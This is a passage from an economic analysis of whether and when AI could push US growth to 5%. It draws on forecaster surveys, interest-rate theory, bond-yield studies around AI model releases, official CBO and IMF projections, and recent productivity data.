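That economist describes a level effect, and could consistently expect 5% growth in the early 2040s while forecasting 3% for 2045–2049. Some of the survey's low forecasts for mid-century may therefore come from people who expect the boom to be over by then. Bayesian Investor finds a return to normal growth implausible, because AI would have permanently removed the shortage of labour. His objection holds if AI can replace nearly all workers, but if AI can do only some of their tasks, the task-based estimates would predict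 saturation.

He also thinks many forecasts in the survey are too low by a factor of about ten, and says he remains confused by the size of the disagreement. He is right that forecasters with good records can be badly wrong about events without precedent, but that applies to his own forecast too. The 35 other superforecasters saw much the same evidence and had a median of 2.5%.

Acemoglu's 0.71% is a ten-year total for productivity, while the 18% in Korinek's model is an annual rate for output, so the two are not directly comparable. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between them, but the annual difference is about 250-fold.

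### From an AGI date to a growth date

Dates for AGI are much easier to find than dates for 5% growth, but adding a few years to an AGI date to estimate a growth date leaves out the probability that AGI never arrives and the probability that it arrives without raising growth to 5%. This calculation would give 2054, for example, because the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 2050 for AGI and Metaculus users expect a boom about four years after AGI.

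Without the condition that AGI arrives this century, the institute's experts give it a 40% chance by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Suppose that 5% growth follows AGI after five years with probability q, and draw straight lines between those dates:

| Chance q that AGI leads to 5% growth | Median date for 5% growth |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2062 |
| 0.9 | 2067 |
| 0.8 | 2074 |
| 0.7 | 2090 |
| 0.6 | after 2100, if ever |

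The Metaculus forecast for growth five years after AGI implies a q of about 0.7, and so a median date of 2090, 36 years later than the simple sum. The 2090 date is nobody's own forecast, because it combines one group's medians with another's and mixes US and world growth. It also leaves out the possibility that AI short of AGI produces 5% growth, which would make the date earlier.

The definition of AGI also matters. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, so its AGI might not be able to build houses or care for patients, and those bottlenecks would lower q. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Both definitions include physical work, so either event should make 5% growth more likely than the institute's AGI would. A later AGI date can therefore go with a higher q,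 and a forecaster who switches to a more demanding definition should change both the date and q.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett come closer than most people to directly forecasting when growth will speed up. Counted from 2025, their ranges in the podcast summary mentioned earlier begin in 2035 for Barnett and 2055 for Erdil. The Metaculus median for a decade of 6% growth falls between those years. But both men are forecasting explosive growth, so their dates for the first five-year period of 5% growth could be earlier.

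## What interest rates and share prices imply about expected growth

Investors who buy 30-year bonds can lose a great deal if they are wrong about the 2040s, while users of forecasting websites lose little, so economists have searched bond prices for signs that investors expect AI to speed up growth. Long-term interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth in the next few decades, but poor evidence about sustained 5% growth, because a boom of that size might change rates too little to stand out.

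### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. Suppose that everyone learns they will be twice as rich in 15 years. An extra $1,000 will matter less to them then than it does now, so they want to save less and borrow more today. But every borrower needs a lender, so the real interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the simplest case, the Ramsey formula gives the result:

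real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth in consumption per person)

Impatience is how much people discount the future merely because it comes later. Aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It equals 1 if someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use 1% for impatience and 1 for aversion as a benchmark, so growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%, and growth of 5% gives 6%. Other values of aversion give quite different results:

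| Aversion to uneven consumption | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 5% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| 2 | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

(For GDP growth of 5%, or about 4.3% per person, the benchmark real rate is 5.3%.)

Yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, are close to a real interest rate. At the end of 2022, the ten-year yield was 1.6%. With the benchmark values, that would imply per-person growth of only 0.6%, so the formula must leave out something that lowers real rates. One likely omission is that people save as insurance against losing their income. Changes in rates are therefore a better guide to expected growth than their level.

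Real rates have risen since the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, track the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They estimate it daily from bond prices with four models, and on average the estimates rose by 1.2 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. But that only roughly reversed the fall from 2007 to those lows, and the rise came mostly in 2021–2023, although ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

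### The measured link between growth and rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested whether real interest rates follow expected growth. They used professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts from a dataset covering 89 countries. For the real rate, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also subtracted estimates of government default risk.

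When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53 across the regressions. At that average, raising expected growth from 2.5% to 5% would lift real rates by about 1.3 points, which is close to their rise since 2020–21. Judging by size alone, the rise could mean that investors have come to expect 5% growth, but its timing makes that unlikely.

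The estimates are rough. Changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and his co-authors also dropped cases in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so the estimates are based mostly on changes far smaller than a move from 2.5% to 5%. In the 2023 draft, they had not finished the section on whether growth expectations cause higher rates, which was to use news about patents.

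Their main subject is much faster growth. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real rates, because people who expect to be very rich or to die soon have little reason to save. There is some evidence that life expectancy affects saving. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. With the benchmark values, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

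In a January 2023 essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or investors were radically underestimating it.

### How visible would a boom be?

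The conclusion is weaker for investors who think a boom possible but not certain. A bond keeps its full value in the worlds where no boom comes. If investors give a boom probability p, the most it can do is remove a fraction p of the value of a bond that matures in T years, so the yield rises by at most

−ln(1 − p) / T

For a 30-year bond and even odds of a boom, the limit is 0.69 / 30, or 2.3 percentage points. It doesn't depend on how fast the boom is, and it also applies to extinction. So even if investors agreed with Erdil and Besiroglu that explosive growth is as likely as not, 30-year real yields would still be far below 31%. Shorter bonds are more sensitive, and even odds of a boom within ten years could add up to 6.9 points to a ten-year yield.

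A single five-year run of 5% growth would be much harder to detect in yields. If investors were certain that growth would be 5% instead of 2.5% in five of the next 30 years, the average growth they expect over that period would rise by 0.42 percentage points. The 30-year real yield would rise by the same amount with an aversion of 1, and by 0.22 points with Chow and colleagues' average estimate. If investors gave the run a 10% chance, as the typical economist in Karger and colleagues' survey does for 2045–2049, the yield would rise by at most about 0.04 points, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary movements.

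### Bond yields around AI model releases

Another approach is to watch how yields move when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. It measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on each side.

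Yields on both ordinary bonds and TIPS fell around the release of new AI models, the opposite of what the Ramsey formula predicts for good news about growth. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release, possibly because outside experts often get early access to the models.

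Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. After a correction for the number of different bonds tested, the 15-day result is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the 30-day result is not (p = 0.13). The pattern does not depend on any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI.

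They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later at around the same time. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, so investors seem to have reacted to AI progress itself. Yields did not rise around the other 13, perhaps because even those releases were mildly good news about AI's eventual capabilities.

Read literally, the fall in yields would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming an aversion of 2. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, more than half of recent US growth. No group in Karger and colleagues' survey expects anything like that. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

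Christensen and Rudebusch checked the result with a nearly identical list of releases but a much shorter window, from the day before each release to the day after, so that less unrelated news would affect the estimates. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by totals of 0.23 to 0.35 points around 26 releases. They call the overall rise in the rate since 2020–21 a puzzle. News about the federal budget explained about a fifth of it, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none.

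Because the two studies share most of their dates, the second mainly shows that the result did not come from the choice of window. Neither study can show that AI has lowered rates overall. Investors may learn more from company earnings and from using AI at work than from release days, and neither study would detect expectations that build up gradually.

How yields move around a release may also depend on whether the model is open or closed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed.

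### How yields can fall when expected growth rises

Most of the explanations depend on who gains from AI. The Ramsey formula treats the country as one person, but the people who buy government bonds may not be those AI makes rich. In a 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and people who rely on wages want safe savings because their prospects have worsened.

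An earlier model by Maresca (2025) gave the opposite result. Households in that model compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. The same economist reached opposite results from reasonable assumptions, which is a good reason not to convert yields mechanically into growth forecasts.

Andrews and Farboodi describe two other mechanisms. Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and since they save a larger share of their income, demand for safe assets rises. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* and a related paper, that falling yields may reflect good news about growth, because faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. If this were the main explanation, one would expect the price of insurance against a US default to have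 changed around the releases, but it did not change much. Björkegren's result fits the models based on inequality slightly better, since open AI models should spread the gains more widely.

Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. If people are unsure what growth will average over the life of a bond, the formula becomes

real rate = impatience + aversion × expected growth − ½ × aversion² × years × variance of average growth

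With an aversion of 1 and a 30-year bond, uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of about four percentage points is enough to cancel the effect on the bond's yield of raising expected growth from 2.5% to 5%. Investors who thought AI might bring either a boom or stagnation could easily be that unsure. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty explains the falls in rates around releases, but it could still be holding down the overall level of rates.

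Chow and colleagues add that growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. If AI keeps producing new things that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar might remain as valuable to them as it is now, however rich they become. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's.

### What else could push rates up

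A sharp rise in real rates could reflect fear of extinction as well as expectations of a boom. In the Ramsey formula, a 3% annual risk of extinction raises the real rate about as much as three percentage points of extra growth would if relative risk aversion is 1. The risk of disasters that people survive lowers real rates, because safe bonds are especially valuable to people who have lost their other wealth.

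Governments compete with other borrowers for savings. According to a research survey that Christensen and Rudebusch cite, a lasting rise in the deficit equal to 1% of GDP raises long-term real yields by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. An older estimate was 0.25 points. By Chow and colleagues' average estimate, yields would change by about that much if five years of 5% growth were certain.

AI companies are also raising a lot of money. A Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they and others will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, and argues that this investment and rising productivity are pushing up interest rates. Companies have to pay for the investment whether or not it eventually speeds up growth, so rates could rise because of hopes that turn out to be wrong.

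Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

### Why share prices are harder to read

A share is a claim on future profits, so its price rises when investors expect higher profits and falls when they discount those profits at a higher interest rate. Faster growth raises both. If profits grow at the same rate as the economy for ever and nothing is uncertain,

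share price / this year's profit = 1 / (real interest rate − growth)

With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 2, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 5% and a share price of 33 times profits. Growth of 5% gives a real rate of 11% and a price of 17 times profits. A boom across the whole economy would therefore halve share prices relative to current profits. With an aversion of 1, the two effects cancel, and below 1, faster growth raises prices. Chow and colleagues note that economists disagree about which case is realistic. (One sentence in their draft states the rule the wrong way round, but their example applies it correctly.)

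Share prices of AI companies in particular can be high without any extra economic growth. Suppose firms replace some workers with software that costs almost as much as the workers did. Output hardly changes, but money that used to go to wages now goes to the software's owners. If 1% of US output shifted this way, profits would rise by about $240 billion a year. At a share price of 25 times profits, the companies receiving the money would gain $6 trillion in value. The asset manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, interprets current share prices as a sign that a small group of capital owners will capture much of the gain.

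AI companies can also take profits from other companies. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests looking at the companies that would lose from AGI as well as those that would gain. If investors expected AGI soon, companies whose main asset is a well-trained workforce should lose value. Their share prices would be a useful test of whether investors expect AI to replace people, but would not show how fast investors expect the economy to grow.

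Some investors may buy AI shares as insurance. A worker who fears that AI will take their job can offset part of the loss by owning shares in the companies that would profit, and may accept a high price for that protection. Share prices can also understate AI's effects, since a breakthrough might come from a company that is not publicly traded, or a government might take most of the profits. Neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved in a consistently unusual way around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

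Companies' spending may reveal more about expected growth than their share prices do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that the largest US technology firms' investment in AI, together with the industry's own forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth with great uncertainty. But the people who approve that spending are among the most optimistic about AI. In a March 2026 interview, Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The simplest explanation is that most buyers of government bonds do not share those expectations.

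## Official projections and the data so far

Official forecasters do not expect a boom either. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects average US growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, including some gain from AI. There is no strong reason in the data so far to change that projection. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 but by only about 2.3% over the year. Much of AI's visible effect comes from building data centres and buying software.

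### Baselines near 2%

CBO starts from potential GDP, which is what the economy could produce with normal use of its workers and equipment. Its growth rate is about the sum of the growth rates of the labour force and output per worker. CBO expects potential GDP to grow by 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8% from 2031 to 2036. Little of that growth comes from a larger population. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects the population to grow by only 0.3% a year over the next decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier.

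The February 2026 baseline was CBO's first to include a separate assumption about AI, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). AEI, a Washington think tank, says the assumption adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Fortune reports that it makes output 1% higher by 2036. With 5% annual growth, output in 2036 would be 36% higher than CBO projects.

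Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would assume a bigger boost, but he told an audience "I don't think anybody can know" its size, according to Columbia Gorge News. In 2025, CBO modeled a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reports that federal debt would then reach 113% of GDP by 2055, compared with 156% in the baseline. The effect on the budget is large, but replacing the tenth of a point CBO now assumes with half a point would raise economic growth only from 1.8% to about 2.2%.

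Other forecasters are more optimistic than CBO, but none forecasts growth close to 5%. The International Monetary Fund's figures in the table come from IANS's *IMF sees US growth at 2.3 pc through 2027* (2026), and those of large banks come from The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). The White House's long-run figure comes from AEI, and its range for 2026 comes from officials' remarks reported by the journalists Lawder and Cowan.

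| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% a year to 2036 |
| IMF, October 2026 | 2.3% | 2.3% | not given |
| Wall Street firms, December 2026 | 2.6% | 1.9–2.5% | not given |
| White House | 3–4% | not given | 3.0% a year |

CBO's 2026 figure is the change from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the fourth quarter of 2026, and its 2027 figure is an average for 2027 and 2028. Federal Reserve officials were also more optimistic than CBO in their December 2025 projections, according to American Action Forum, another think tank.

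In these short-run forecasts, AI affects growth mainly through companies' spending on it. The banks expect slower growth in 2027 partly because they expect AI investment to rise more slowly. David Mericle, chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, does not expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. That fits Goldman's estimate that AI will add only 0.4 points to US growth by 2034.

### Why official forecasts rarely mention 5%

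CBO's job is to give Congress a single projection of revenue and spending under current law. According to the CSIS paper, each 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth changes the total federal deficit over ten years by about $300 billion. If CBO assumed a boom that never came, Congress could commit money the government would not have, so there is a decent case for caution even if a boom is possible.

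A baseline also gives little information about unlikely outcomes. The IMF publishes some probabilities, but the ones IANS reports are all for bad outcomes, such as a 30% chance that US growth falls below 1% in 2027. CBO puts a two-thirds chance on 2026 growth falling between 0.5% and 3.9%. Assuming a normal distribution, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points and a rough chance of 6% that growth exceeds 5% in that single year.

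The chance of growth averaging 5% over five years would be practically zero if each year's error were independent of the others, because the errors would tend to cancel out, and about 4% if every year missed the projection by the same amount. The typical economist in Karger and colleagues' survey put the chance at 2% for 2025–2029, between those two figures. But ranges like CBO's usually reflect the surprises of past decades, mostly recessions and price shocks, so they are a poor guide to the chance that AI will do most of the economy's work by the 2040s.

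CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, has cited growth of 5% to 6% only as the rate needed to stabilise federal debt through growth alone. He was assuming interest rates of 4% to 5%, according to UA.News's summary of his remarks from Fortune. He thinks faster growth would help but is unlikely to be enough without changes to taxes and spending.

### The White House's 6%

The Trump adviser reported in May 2026 to be projecting 6% growth was Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council. That month, the economist Menzie Chinn published a blog post with a title in which Hassett puts growth "north of four, north of five, north of even six percent". So 6% was the highest of three figures. A later post, *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026), treats Hassett's forecast as 5% for 2027. One year of 5% growth would not be sustained growth, and the White House's own long-run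 figure is 3.0%.

Chinn also checked the forecasts against the data available in August 2026. Output was following the average forecast from the Wall Street Journal's April survey of economists, well below the path needed to reach Hassett's number.

In February, administration officials predicted that investment in factories and AI data centres could push growth above 6% for a single quarter, the first of 2026. Actual growth that quarter was 2.5%.

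### Growth and productivity in 2025 and 2026

US output grew by 2.1% in 2025, but recent quarterly growth has been uneven. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts the official figures, which now put annualised growth at 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (during a 43-day government shutdown), 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the third quarter at 4.3%. Compounding the four quarters gives growth of about 2.3% over the year.

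If the economy grows 2.6% in 2026, as the banks expect, growth for 2025 and 2026 will average about 2.35%. The economy would then have to grow 6.8% a year from 2027 through 2029 to average 5% over Karger and colleagues' first period.

Real final sales to private domestic purchasers, the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment, rose at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter. This figure could easily mislead. Economists watch the measure because it leaves out volatile items, but those include imports, so an American company's purchase of a foreign-made chip raises final sales without raising US output.

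BEA first estimated growth for the quarter at 3.4%. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout. But The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had revised software prices. If software was cheaper than statisticians first thought, the same spending bought more of it, so real investment was higher. The revision raised growth in current dollars by 0.6 points and real growth by 0.9, so roughly a third of the change in real growth came from lower estimated inflation. BEA will publish a third estimate on 23 December.

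Labour productivity has grown faster than it did in the 2010s. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew 3.7% and hours 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). BLS published that figure before BEA raised its estimate of GDP and will probably revise it upwards. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) initially estimated growth of 2.2% for 2025.

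The annual figures are a better guide than the quarterly ones. When productivity rose by 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute warned that "one quarter does not a trend make", and the same is true of the latest quarterly figure. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI can't have caused all of that improvement, because companies didn't have useful generative AI for much of the period.

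### Did AI cause the productivity pickup?

Labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS paper, argues that AI had nothing to do with this rise. He thinks the main cause was labour hoarding. After the pandemic, companies that had struggled to hire kept more workers than they needed. Output could then grow for a while without extra staff, which raised output per hour. This is a level effect, so the boost to growth ends once the spare workers are busy or gone.

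Luck has three pieces of evidence. A breakdown of growth shows that slower growth in labour input accounts for the whole pickup, while growth in capital input fell. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of TFP, which corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, rose by only 0.07% in the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity rose by 2.5%. Across industries, labour hoarding during the pandemic predicted later productivity gains, but none of six measures of AI use was a statistically significant predictor.

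The first of these is the weakest, because if AI let firms produce the same output with fewer people, that would also appear as slower growth in labour input. The TFP estimate is more persuasive, although it is noisy and covers only one year. The comparison of industries makes a large AI effect unlikely, but it could easily miss a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point. Luck's evidence makes it unsafe to extend the recent pickup into the 2030s as if AI had caused it, but it is little help in predicting what better AI might do by then.

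### How a data centre enters GDP

One way of calculating GDP is to add up spending:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $6 billion goes on imported chips and equipment and $4 billion on American construction, wiring and design. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes equipment made abroad, not because imports reduce American output. The direct effect on US growth is therefore smaller than technology companies' headline budgets suggest.

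Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, about a fifth of the year's total. The contribution was probably larger in the third quarter of 2026. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), attributes that quarter's growth to "the continuation of the rampant AI boom" and strength elsewhere, and expects growth to depend increasingly on investment in AI and defence.

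Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres every year, the spending makes GDP higher but adds nothing to its growth rate after the first year. US GDP is about $32 trillion at current prices. Raising growth from 2.5% to 5% through spending alone would require AI investment, net of imports, to increase by about $800 billion in the first year and by slightly more in each later one. After five years it would be about $4.4 trillion a year higher than at the start, or more than a tenth of the economy. AI investment could help the US reach 5% in a good year, but sustained 5% growth would need the data centres to make other work more productive.

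Building a data centre adds to GDP and to hours worked, whether the finished building later runs valuable software or stands empty. The data centre raises total factor productivity (TFP) only if the economy later gets more output than the extra capital and labour would explain.

GDP also doesn't subtract depreciation. If a company scraps its chips after five years and buys replacements, the replacements count as new investment, even if the company ends up with no more computing power than before. This matters more for chips than for railways or power lines, which last for decades.

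A boom that depends on rising investment can also reverse. The IMF modelled a scenario in which AI earns disappointing returns and share prices fall by 20%. In that scenario, US output would be 1.8% below the baseline by 2028, a loss almost twice the total gain that CBO expects from AI by 2036.

### Use is spreading faster than results

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. The survey counts a firm whether it uses AI for one task or for most of its work, so it is a better measure of how widely AI has spread than of how heavily firms use it. *Productivity Growth*, a 2025 paper from the US Congressional Research Service (CRS), judged that AI use at work was probably not widespread enough to boost productivity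 immediately.

Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

Earnings are an imperfect guide to productivity. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs and competition forces them to lower prices, output can rise while profits stay the same. A firm can also increase its profits without producing more, by paying less in wages and keeping the difference. Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, although AI is only one possible reason. Even so, McKinsey's figure,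 which has stayed at 37%, is hard to reconcile with AI having had a large effect on the whole economy so far.

One would expect the clearest gains in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

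A bottleneck would explain a gap of this size. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind each release and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. If everything else, such as design, testing and review, takes as long as before, then

releases = 1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.30

which is the 30% that the researchers found. Even if writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. The calculation is an illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and the true share of coding is unknown. The extra code may also have been less useful than what programmers wrote before. The downloads suggest a further limit, because software that nobody installs adds little to anybody's output.

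### The productivity J-curve

Optimists have a good reason to expect weak productivity figures at first. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that official statistics understate productivity growth when a major new technology arrives and overstate it later.

If an insurance company moves 5% of its staff from handling claims to redesigning the work around AI, its measured productivity falls by about 5%, because statisticians mostly don't count a better way of working as output. A few years later, the company handles many more claims with the same staff and computers. Measured productivity then rises by more than it should, because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that explains the gain. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

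Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this to computer hardware and software. When they counted the hidden investments that went with them, their estimate of US TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official measure. The result depends on how they inferred the value of those investments from companies' share prices, which also reflect market power and investors' moods.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using Census Bureau data on American factories for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, especially if they belonged to older firms. Earlier adopters grew faster over time, but that comparison includes only factories that survived, so it may overstate AI's benefits. Most of the AI in these data was industrial equipment, which is harder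 to install than a chatbot.

The J-curve is a weak argument about AI today, mainly because a technology that never raises productivity would also produce disappointing early numbers. Recent US data also don't show the predicted dip, since productivity growth has picked up. Labour hoarding could be hiding a dip, but only if two unobserved effects offset each other.

The J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of growth, because the error in measured growth depends on how fast hidden investment is rising, not on how large it is. For true growth of 5% to appear as 2.3%, hidden investment would have to rise by 2.7% of GDP, or about $860 billion, in one year, and by a similar share of GDP every year after that. So the J-curve is a fair reason to expect stronger growth later, but the US is almost certainly not growing at 5% already.

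### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP values goods and services mostly at what people pay for them, so a free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon of work at home adds almost nothing to GDP. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given American consumers $97 billion of such benefits in 2024. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to go without AI for a month, then multiplied the average answer, $98, by the number of users.

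That is about 0.3% of GDP. If these benefits doubled every year, they would soon be large, but they can't simply be added to GDP growth. Clean water, antibiotics and ordinary web searches are also worth far more to people than they pay for them, and GDP leaves out that extra value too.

AI can even lower measured output while making people better off. A student who replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot lowers GDP unless the student spends the money on something else. Quality improvements also complicate measurement, because statisticians have to judge how much of a price change reflects a better product. The revision to software prices shows that such judgements can noticeably change measured growth in a quarter.

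Forecasts of 5% growth nearly always refer to official GDP. Someone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits could therefore reasonably predict that growth will stay near 2%, if they expect most of those benefits to be free or badly measured.

### Experts underestimated AI's progress on tests

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared experts' forecasts with recent results on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it says the results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts' growth forecasts might also be too low, since many of them come from the same panels.

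Correcting the mistake would change the growth forecasts of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey only a little. If they raised the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 from 14% to 50% and reduced the probabilities of the other two scenarios proportionally, their implied growth forecast for 2045–2049 would rise from about 2.6% to about 3.0%. Their forecasts may well be too low, but the error would have to be in their views of how AI affects the economy, which benchmark scores don't measure.

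Benchmarks also tend to use tasks whose answers are quick to check. Much of the gain on such tasks can be lost before a product is finished, as the gap between code written and software released shows.

The same groups' growth forecasts have held up reasonably well so far. Their medians for 2025–2029 were 2.4% to 2.5%, and growth in the first two years looks likely to average slightly less. AI scored higher on tests than expected during those years. Two years is too short a period to judge forecasts for the 2040s, particularly if firms need a decade to reorganise. For people who expect capable AI to multiply growth, the test results matter much more than the growth data, because each year sooner that capable AI arrives brings their date for 5% growth forward by almost a year.
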